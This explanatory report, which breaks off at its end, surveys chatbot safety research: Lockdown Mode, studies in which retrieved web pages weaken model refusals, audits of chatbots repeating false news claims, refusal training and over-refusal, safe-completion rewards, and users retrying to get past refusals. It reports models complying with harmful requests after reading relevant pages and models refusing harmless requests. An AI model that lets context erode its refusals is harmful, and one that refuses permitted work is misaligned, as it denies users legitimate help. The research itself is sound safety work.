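People can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single conversation when they need something it blocks, such as today's news. This makes the setting more convenient, but the risk returns for that conversation. Someone who turns it off to look up a hotel and then asks about a confidential contract in the same chat no longer has its protection for the contract.

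Willison also infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against determined attempts to steal data. OpenAI's announcement largely supports this. In it, the company says that some network features carry risks that the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address, and it labels those features "Elevated Risk". OpenAI has left live access on for most users, judging that they do not need the stricter mode.

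## Experiments comparing chatbots with and without web retrieval

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode blocks live web pages to protect users from attackers who want their data. Web pages can also make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request, even if nobody has tampered with them. Researchers have measured this by giving models the same requests with and without retrieval, which means looking up documents and adding their text to the conversation. The effect is large in some small open models and slight in several commercial ones.

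### Better answers and fewer refusals

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered without retrieval, then with software that let it search Wikipedia, and then with software that let it search the open web. When it had search, the model decided whether to use it.

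Yu and colleagues found that retrieval improved Llama 3.2's answers, which another model graded from 1 to 5 against reference documents. Access to Wikipedia raised the average grade from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions about Wikipedia articles. Web search raised it from 3.30 to between 3.59 and 3.68 on questions about other web pages.

The models also refused fewer requests. The table gives the percentage of 200 unsafe requests, on subjects such as violence and fraud, that each model refused. The safety prompt is an added instruction to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer before sending it.

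| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, safety prompt | Web | Web, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 96 | 68 | 84 | 55 | 77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98 | 86 | 97 | 88 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 79 | 83 | 78 | 93 |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 95 | 81 | 87 | 79 | 78 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 85 | 76 | 89 | 94 |

The safety prompt usually helped, but not always. With web search, it recovered about half of what Qwen had lost but did not help Mistral. When GPT-4o-mini used Wikipedia, the prompt coincided with fewer refusals.

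Yu and colleagues also tried a second program for searching the web. GPT-4o-mini refused 85% of the requests with it, close to its 89% with the first program. Qwen refused 82%, compared with 55% with the first. Both programs used the same search engine, so Qwen's lower refusal rate with the first program is probably due largely to how that program directed it. Yu and colleagues suspect that instructions to search, fetch and summarise make a model concentrate on finishing the task and give less weight to whether it should do it.

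A model that stops refusing does not necessarily give a harmful answer. On a five-point scale where 5 means completely harmless, GPT-4o-mini's average score on these requests fell only from 4.93 to between 4.73 and 4.78 with retrieval. Qwen's fell from 4.91 to between 4.14 and 4.27, and a reply that scores 4 still contains nothing harmful. However, an average can stay high even when a few replies are dangerous. Qwen's average fell further, from 4.82 to about 3.7, on a second test made up of harmful tasks for web agents.

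Refusal is an even weaker measure of safety in the study's two bias tests. One question was whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence. A sourced answer may well serve the user better than a refusal, so the lower refusal rates on these tests do not clearly show a loss of safety.

Yu and colleagues write that models with retrieval often behaved less safely than "uncensored" versions of the same models, whose refusals had been deliberately removed. That was true of some models on the bias tests. But on both tests of harmful requests in the main experiment, every open model with retrieval refused at least slightly more often than its uncensored version. In an additional test using a search method that matches passages by meaning, Llama with retrieval refused less often than its uncensored version (68% of requests compared with 78% on one harm test, and 36% compared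 with 54% on the other).

In further tests with Llama, a single retrieved document caused most of the change. Neither adding more documents nor using a search method that found the right ones about three times as often made much difference. Retrieval did not make replies to 250 harmless prompts any more harmful. It reduced refusals less in larger models. With access to Wikipedia, a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters refused 68% of the unsafe requests and one with 27 billion refused 94%. Without it, both refused nearly all of them.

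### The page and the act of fetching it

In these tests, a model with retrieval had new instructions, wrote its own searches and chose its own pages. Any of these differences might have reduced its refusals. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these possible causes by choosing the page in advance. They matched 1,405 real web pages to 320 harmful requests. Each page contained arguments against the harmful behaviour, neutral information or practical help with it.

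Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then received the requests in four ways. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average scores were:

- 1.80 when the model received only the request
- 2.47 when the prompt also contained the text of the page
- 2.66 when the model had to fetch the page and answer the harmful request from it
- 2.44 when the model fetched the page first, for a harmless reason, and received the harmful request afterwards

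Most of the increase therefore came from having the page's text in the conversation. Fetching the page to answer the harmful request added about 0.2 points. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, because a model that has begun to act on a request seems less likely to refuse it. They tested whether an extra exchange before the harmful request could explain the increase, but a harmless exchange alone produced only about a third of it.

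Fetching pages beforehand did not worsen the models' answers to trivia questions, so a developer might adopt it as a safeguard. It suits a chatbot that works from a fixed set of documents, but the pages a general chatbot needs usually depend on the user's request.

Even pages that warned against the behaviour made the replies more harmful, raising the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. This 25% increase is in a score that starts at 1, not in the number of requests the models complied with. The score rose in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five.

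In one case, a Qwen model refused to write a bomb threat. When given a page of instructions for fire wardens on responding to such threats, it wrote a detailed one, although the page covered only evacuation and reporting. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in such replies were often missing from the page and must have come from the model's training. The refusals returned when the researchers hid the subject's keywords in the page. Pages on unrelated subjects did no harm, with an average score of 1.72.

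A relevant page thus seems to lead the model to give information from its training that it would otherwise withhold. If so, blocking dangerous pages would only partly solve the problem. Blocking them is also hard, as a safety classifier flagged only 39% of the pages that directly enabled the harmful behaviour. Removing the subject from the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, should work better against this effect, because the model would have less of this information to give.

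The main experiment ordered the models to fetch a page, so its results may be worse than those in ordinary use, where a model can refuse before it searches and never read the page. When Nawal and colleagues gave eleven models only the harmful request and let them decide whether to search, six searched for at least 27% of the requests and ten for at least 5%.

### Pages with and without the answer

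A page can also be dangerous simply because it contains the information the user wants. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* with 346 harmful questions whose answers are on Wikipedia. They gave five open models no documents, a set that included the answer, a set on the same topic without the answer, or a set on unrelated, safe topics. The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

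| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Documents containing the answer helped every model give it. This ability to use documents also makes retrieval useful. On harmless questions from another test, the models' accuracy rose from 4–10% to 82–92% when the documents contained the answer.

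Indira Saravanan and Fraser also used three automated judges to decide whether each reply was harmful. Documents that were on the topic of the question but lacked the answer had mixed effects. With them, three of the models gave about as many harmful replies as without documents, or fewer. Phi-4 gave slightly more, and Qwen gave clearly more. For example, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no documents, but when given these documents, it said they did not contain the method and then described one anyway.

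Harmful replies were least common when the documents were unrelated to the question, but some of the refusals offered little protection. Phi-4 refused a question about causing fatal car accidents as inappropriate when it had no documents, but when it had documents about gardening, it refused because they did not cover the subject. The second kind of refusal may disappear once a search finds a relevant page.

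The choice of models explains part of the difference between these results and the 25% increase that Nawal and colleagues found for pages of warnings. By their figures, such pages raised the average score of their four Qwen models by 37% and that of their other four models by 12%. Both studies tested the same versions of Gemma and Llama, and pages of warnings had no clear effect on those two. The two studies still differ on neutral pages about the topic, which raised Gemma's average score from 2.02 to 2.61 and Llama's from 1.76 to 2.05 in Nawal and colleagues' tests, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found no such increase in harmful replies from either model. Developers therefore have to test each model to find out whether retrieval weakens its refusals.

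### How far the results apply to leading models

Most of the models in these experiments are much smaller than those behind leading chatbots. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service. The requests came from researchers' collections, so the experiments cannot measure how often real users ask such things or how users would react to a refusal.

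The scores also depend on automated judges. In all three studies, people checked samples of the judgements and mostly agreed with them, but judges built for different purposes can give very different results. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, one judge flagged 0.2% of the replies about fraud and another flagged 16.2% of the same replies.

The best evidence on larger models comes from Nawal and colleagues' tests of six commercial ones. Pages of warnings raised scores by only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which had the strongest refusals. The increase was 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By late 2026 all six models were well behind the leading ones, so the results do not measure the size of the effect in current products.

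Yu and colleagues also tested a complete product, OpenAI's Operator, which can use websites on its own. It refused 79% of the unsafe requests, compared with 97% for a model without tools. Web access may explain only part of the gap, because Operator can do much more than retrieve pages.

Products usually have filters as well. When Nawal and colleagues added an output filter to their open models, the share of replies that were at least partly harmful fell to 5.1% with a fetched page and 3.6% without one. The filter narrowed the gap between the two conditions to about 1.5 percentage points, but its false positive rate was between 21% and 25%.

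Switching off retrieval can prevent many harmful replies from a small open model with weak refusals. It is likely to prevent few from a commercial model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests, and users lose the better answers that retrieval provides.

### NewsGuard's audits of false claims

A chatbot can also do harm by misinforming someone who asks an innocent question, such as one about the news. In an international survey reported in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), 10% of respondents used chatbots for news.

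NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests about ten leading chatbots with questions on false claims spreading online. A chatbot can correct the claim, repeat it or decline to answer. The percentages below come from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), Talbot and Olson's *AI False Claims Monitor* (2025), NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) and NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

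| Audit | Repeated the claim | Declined | Corrected the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18 | 31 | 51 |
| June 2025 | 28 | 12 | 60 |
| July 2025 | 20 | 5 | 75 |
| August 2025 | 35 | 0 | 65 |
| January 2026 | over 28 | | |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots stopped declining to answer prompts and repeated false claims almost twice as often. Per 100 prompts, they refused 31 fewer times, corrected 14 more false claims and repeated 17 more. Whether they got better or worse depends on how one counts a refusal. NewsGuard (2025) also publishes a broader failure rate that counts refusals as failures, and this rate fell from 49% to 35%.

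Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share of false replies rose from 26% to 35%, so the drop in refusals does not explain the whole change. One possible reason for the rise is that the chatbots had declined the hardest questions in 2024.

The monthly figures also vary widely. The rate of false replies rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, nearly as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard uses new claims each time, and some are harder to check than others, so comparing two months gives only a rough idea of the trend. Because every question concerns a falsehood in circulation, the rates are also weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions.

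### Whether web search explains the change

NewsGuard blames web search, saying that chatbots used to cite their cutoffs or avoid sensitive topics but now search a web that propagandists have filled with false stories. Talbot and Olson describe a case from the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, when a claim spread that flight data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The tracking service and the airline both denied it. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of eleven chatbots repeated it as fact. The Telegraph and an Australian news site had also carried the story, so it was not confined to propaganda sites. An offline chatbot could not have picked up the claim or the denials.

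The case shows how search can spread a falsehood, but not that search caused the rise over the year. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that between the audits, developers both gave chatbots web access and updated them to decline fewer prompts. The audits cannot separate the effects of these changes.

NewsGuard's explanation fits Perplexity particularly poorly. Perplexity was already a search service in August 2024, when it repeated none of the false claims, but a year later it repeated 46%, according to Euronews (2025). Gaining web access cannot explain that rise, although worse pages to draw on might. The chatbots also differed widely in August 2025, when Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17% and ChatGPT 40%. If NewsGuard put 30 prompts to each chatbot, as it did in June, Claude's figure represents only three replies, but the gap of nine replies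 between Claude and ChatGPT is still substantial.

The choice of sources may matter more than web access itself. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, February 2026) describes an audit in which NewsGuard asked voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, but Amazon's Alexa+ never did. NewsGuard attributed Alexa+'s result to its access to accurate news sources. The task also tests whether an assistant will refuse to produce falsehoods on request, so refusals may also have contributed to the result.

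### The broadcasters' tests of ordinary news questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked them 30 questions based on what audiences search for. Journalists then assessed 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had written them.

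The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. The most common was bad sourcing, such as citations that did not support the claim, which affected 31% of replies. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20%. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its replies, about twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing.

Web access did not ensure that answers were current. In late May 2025, more than five weeks after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him in at least one reply when asked who the pope was. Copilot's reply included the date of his death. Copilot also relied on a 2006 BBC article to report that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Fast-moving stories were especially difficult. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of replies about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared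 with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The assistants refused to answer 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study that used replies from December 2024. The EBU and BBC connect this with NewsGuard's findings and argue that assistants make more mistakes when they try to answer everything.

The BBC's results do not fit that argument well. Between its two rounds of tests, refusals fell from 13 to one, but the share of replies with a significant inaccuracy also fell, from 31% to 25%, and the share with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37%. Some of the improvement may be due to easier questions, since the second round had fewer about developing stories. The BBC also tested different versions of the products in each round. Even so, the results show that a chatbot can refuse less without making more errors.

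The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Their prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which most users would not do, so the sourcing figures may be a poor guide to everyday use.

### Chatbots and search engines in 2026

A search engine may be the fairest comparison for a chatbot with web access, since many people would otherwise use one. In July 2026 NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on such a comparison, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

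Six chatbots with web access corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than search engines to leave it completely unchallenged. NPR counted a search engine as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the links, although they too use material from the web. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the "failed" replies gave useful context.

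Some replies fell between success and failure. Meta AI, for example, treated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real reporting and did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. Source quality also mattered, since Claude's unsuccessful replies cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did.

None of these audits included the same chatbot with search switched off, so they cannot measure what web access adds or takes away. Such a comparison would have to weigh cases like NPR's question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled in June 2026. All six chatbots corrected the premise. A chatbot with an earlier cutoff and no search would have had no report of who was responsible. It could have declined to answer, denied that the attack had happened or accepted the user's version.

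## Training a model to refuse, and the harmless requests it refuses too

A chatbot may decline a question about the news because it lacks the facts, but refusal training makes it decline requests it could carry out. These often include harmless requests, especially ones worded like forbidden requests.

### From written rules to refusals

Developers start from written rules. For each category of risky request, such as erotic content or private information, OpenAI has a specification that defines safe and unsafe answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company taught such rules to o1 and o3, models that reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI added the relevant rules to a risky request, instructed a model to consult them, and recorded its reasoning and answer. A second model, also given the rules, discarded the unsafe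 answers. OpenAI then removed the rules from the requests and trained the chatbot on the remaining examples, so it had to learn to recall the rules.

A simpler method trains a model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The method needs few refusals. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, cite earlier work in which training on about 5% refusals produced safe replies to about 95% of harmful requests. They trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest refused more than 75%.

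The developer can also weight the two kinds of example differently. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model finds the desired reply unlikely. With a weight α between 0 and 1, the total is:

loss = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests)

Training focuses mostly on refusing when α is close to 1 and mostly on being helpful when α is close to 0.

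In RLHF, when raters prefer a refusal over instructions for making a bomb, the reward model learns to score such refusals higher. Some developers replace the raters with a rule that checks whether the reply is harmful. Under that rule alone, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so the training also has to reward helpful answers.

### How to kill a Python process

A training example might pair the question "How can I kill my neighbour without getting caught?" with the reply "I can't help with that." Training adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more likely after that question. A programmer who asks how to kill a Python process needs a short command that stops a running Python program. But the model uses the same weights for both questions, and they share some wording, so the adjustment can also make it more likely to refuse the programmer.

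Llama 2, an open model from Meta, mistakenly refused a harmless programming question. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes its refusal to explain "how to harm or kill any living being, including a Python process".

Lu and colleagues measured how far a refusal spreads from one request to another. If x is the request in the training example and x′ is a different request, then approximately:

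change in the probability of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when the adjustments that change the model's reply to x also change its reply to x′. The researchers calculated it for the first token of the reply, because a reply that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. K between harmful requests and harmless ones that resembled them stayed high throughout training. The training made the model refuse more without making it better at distinguishing the two. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more of the similar harmless ones, and its refusal rate for those passed 20%. Partway through its training, the smallest model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

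To reduce over-refusal, Lu and colleagues added an earlier training stage that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. They report that over-refusal fell and the model kept most of its safety. However, the added stage used the 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, which was also one of the five tests of over-refusal, so the score on that test is not a fair measure of success.

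### The harmless parts of a harmful request

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless material. In a request for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as customers, the harmless parts include asking for help, mentioning a video and wanting to promote a product. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, call these parts refusal triggers, because a model trained to refuse the whole request can learn to associate them with refusing.

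To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request for a way to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it. They also made three more versions of each, each with less of the original detail than the last.

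They then trained a version of Llama 3 that had almost no refusals left. Before training, it refused 4% of the rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When harmless examples had 80% of the weight, it still refused 71%, but only 45% of the versions furthest from the original wording. The model refused less often as requests became less similar to those in training, as one would expect if it had learned surface cues.

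Developers usually balance refusals with ordinary harmless examples, such as general instructions, which look nothing like the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues used the rewritten requests instead, paired with helpful answers, so that harmful intent was the main difference between the requests to refuse and the requests to answer. They needed only 248 of these examples, compared with about 22,000 ordinary ones. The table gives the results for Llama 3 in percent.

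| Test | Before training | Ordinary examples | Rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Harmless but risky-looking requests refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The rewritten requests prevented most of the damage to maths and database tasks, where words such as "drop" and "execute" have harmless technical meanings. But the model refused fewer harmful requests with them than with the ordinary examples. In most of Xue and colleagues' results, refusals stayed above the starting level, although they write that their method brings refusals below it.

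A chatbot that refuses nearly every school maths problem would be useless, so the middle column probably overstates how often commercial models refuse harmless requests. Lu and colleagues also used ordinary examples, and found that refusals of look-alikes were far less common. The study counted refusals with a keyword search, which can mistake an answer for a refusal. The comparison between the two kinds of example is more useful than the rates.

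### Counting both kinds of error

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests designed to look harmful. The method goes back to XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023. They wrote 250 harmless prompts by hand, including the Python question, and paired them with harmful prompts in similar words. OR-Bench, introduced by Cui and colleagues in 2024, uses about 80,000 automatically generated prompts in ten categories, with a smaller set of especially hard ones. It also includes harmful prompts, so that a model cannot score well by answering every request.

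Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended XSTest's approach to 340 harmless prompts of 12 types, including one asking how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of them, Llama 3.3 refused 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 27.4%. Qwen2-VL refused almost half of the questions about historical events, a category that included the consequences of the Srebrenica massacre. It also refused the largest share of harmful prompts, about 91%, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1.

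Refusals were much more common in longer conversations set in an invented scenario, such as a magical world or an ethics course. Qwen2-VL refused about 70% of these prompts. But some of these refusals are easier to defend than refusing to discuss Christmas lights, because many of the prompts would be unsafe outside their scenario, and a person with bad intentions can invent a scenario too.

With only four models, over-refusal can look like the price of safety. Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, from May 2026, covered 21 open models and found no such pattern. It measured two rates:

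- the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused
- the harmful compliance rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that produced an unsafe reply

The table gives both rates on OR-Bench, in percent, for nine of the models.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.04 | 13.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 4.36 |
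| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.67 | 0.46 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance was −0.03, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about one rate from the other. Mistral refused the fewest harmless prompts but gave an unsafe reply to about one harmful prompt in seven. Falcon and Qwen 2.5 72B tied for the fewest unsafe replies, but Falcon refused almost a tenth of the harmless prompts, while Qwen refused hardly any. Airavata, a model made for India, did badly on both measures.

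This is consistent with the training experiments, in which the two kinds of refusal rose together. Those experiments varied the amount of the same training given to one model, while the audit compared models trained with different data and methods. Better training can improve both rates, as it did for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The over-refusal rates are also more reliable than the rates of harmful compliance. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every reply. The over-refusal rates from the two judges had a correlation of 0.99, but the harmful compliance rates had a correlation of only 0.36. The judges differed mainly on replies that gave some help along with a warning. For Llama 3.1 8B on a hate speech test, one judge put the harmful compliance rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

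Averages also hide which users the refusals affect. On the same hate-speech test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote of being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory. Airavata had the opposite problem, giving unsafe replies to 9% of hateful prompts about mental disability.

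The audit left out commercial models, and most of the open models it tested were well behind the leading ones by the time it appeared, so its rates are a poor guide to what users of the latest chatbots experience.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Sorting requests into allowed and forbidden is hard when the same request could come from a hobbyist or a bomber. OpenAI's announcement *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking might be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building an explosive.

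Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI put a similar question to o3 in two wordings that asked for the same information. o3 gave detailed technical figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but a one-line refusal when the wording was more suspicious. A user with bad intentions could therefore get the answer by choosing the right words, while a professional who worded the question clumsily could be refused.

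OpenAI changed the training for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In safe-completion training, the model learns to choose between three kinds of reply. It can answer in full, give general guidance without dangerous details, or decline with a brief reason and a safer alternative. The training then scores each reply for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores:

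reward = h × s

Suppose full instructions for something dangerous score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal that scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.1. A reply that explains the risks and refers the user to a licensed professional might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Finding a safe way to help therefore brings a higher reward than a bare refusal. A minor breach of the rules lowers the safety score only partly, so the penalty depends on how serious the breach is.

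OpenAI also rewrote its rules on crime. The test used to be whether a user was asking for instructions, and is now whether the reply would make a crime materially easier to commit. For instance, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but no detailed guidance. Intent still matters to some extent, because the model should refuse if the user openly states a plan to hurt someone, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

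Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 risky prompts from ChatGPT users, comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the others. Human reviewers of a sample about illegal behaviour judged 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

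Safety improved more between o3 and GPT-5's reasoning version than in the controlled comparison. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 15% of its unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's. But GPT-5 was a stronger model with different training data, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of safe completions, and the controlled one is better evidence.

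OpenAI's four-point helpfulness scale automatically gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The safe-completion model's lead of more than a point on malicious requests therefore mostly means that it offered advice or alternatives where the other model simply declined. Such replies are useful to a person in distress but of little value to a criminal. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime, though Yuan and colleagues think these failures were mostly less serious. All of these tests were OpenAI's own, and reviewers still considered about a tenth of GPT-5's replies in the sample unsafe.

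Other researchers have tried to make refusals more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adds explanations and suggestions of safe alternatives to refusals without changing which requests the model refuses.

### How users react to a refusal

Users dislike refusals, especially those made on ethical grounds. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to the same prompt. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16%. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, or 4% when the other model gave an ordinary reply.

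The penalty for refusing was smaller when the prompt was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was longer or closer to the user's request. Voters could see the other model's response, so a refusal looked worse than it would have alone. A vote also reflects what the user wanted, and a user who wants something dangerous will prefer the model that supplies it.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested the effects of a refusal's wording and the user's motive separately. They gave 480 Americans a harmless or malicious reason for asking a question and showed them one of five kinds of reply, from a flat refusal to a full answer. The motive made little difference to how people felt about the replies, and full answers were the most popular even when the assigned motive was malicious. Among the other replies, people preferred general information without usable details, which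 produced less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal. However, the participants were playing a part and may have reacted differently from people with a real need.

A user may mistake this popular kind of reply for a complete answer, because Zheng and colleagues designed it to be vague and not to state that the model was holding anything back. OpenAI's example of a safe completion is more open, since GPT-5's reply first states what it will not provide.

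Developers' training methods may discourage partial answers. Zheng and colleagues tested six models used to score replies, including GPT-4o, and found that the models often ranked partial answers below every other alternative to a full answer. Several of the models gave flat refusals the top score when the user's motive was malicious. Chatbots trained with such scores will give more of the refusals that users like least.

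*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, worded their replies to 200 harmful prompts. Most of the models usually justified their refusals by calling the request wrong or harmful, rather than citing company policy or a lack of ability. They often suggested something safer but seldom softened the refusal in other ways. Li and colleagues argue that such moral judgements could shame or provoke people who ask about sensitive subjects, although they did not study users' reactions.

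In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated replies in a series of 18 exchanges. Some replies were refusals for lack of reliable information. Giving a reason for a refusal made people more satisfied when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. People preferred invented answers to refusals, even though they rated the invented answers as less accurate than true ones. Training a model on such ratings alone would teach it to make things up.

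Ratings do not show whether a refusal drives people away. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this effect from public logs of conversations with 15 models. A model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time, so he compared users who happened to get a refusal with users who got an answer to nearly the same prompt, and checked whether they sent another message. This comparison matters because people who ask risky questions tend to leave early anyway. For one model, it reduced the apparent effect of a refusal from 21 percentage points to 3.

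Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was for the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023. For the January 2024 version, the drop was about 10 points. The effect also varied between users of the same model. A refusal from GPT-4o lowered the chance by 7.6 points among general users and 2.9 among those who asked riskier questions. Most of these models are old, and the logs come from websites popular with enthusiasts and testers, so a company would need to measure its own users. It would also have to decide whether it minds losing a particular user, since some leave after failing to get help with something harmful.

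### Users who keep trying

If a model's refusals depend partly on chance, they give little protection against a user who can keep asking. In one group of GPT-3.5 users that Kireyev studied, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pressed it further. About 17% used known tricks for getting round safeguards, compared with 5% of the messages that followed an answer. Many users instead sent an empty message, which made the model reply again, often with what it had just refused to provide.

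Li and colleagues found that their 16 models complied with 21% of the harmful prompts on a single attempt, 17% fully and 4% in part. Only about 2% of the requests triggered a separate safety filter. An automated classifier had labelled the prompts unsafe, and developers may permit some of what it flags, so not every one of these replies breaks the developer's own rules. The 21% figure also combines results from models of very different quality.

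More training reduces the problem but does not remove it. Xue and colleagues tested Llama 2 against attacks that interfere with the opening of the model's reply, where refusals are usually decided. Before their training, 48% of the attacks in one set of harmful requests succeeded. Afterwards, 18% succeeded if the harmless training examples were ordinary ones, and 25% if they were rewritten requests. The model trained with ordinary examples also refused 51% of school maths problems, compared with 1% for the other.

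Refusals can also weaken when nobody is trying to bypass them, as they did in the experiments where a model first read a relevant web page. For these reasons, developers rarely rely on refusal training alone, and many add separate filters.

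## Separate filters that check prompts and answers

A filter can be much smaller than the chatbot it protects because it only has to score a message or a reply. An attacker who gets a request past the model's refusals still has to get it past the filter.

### From a policy to a score

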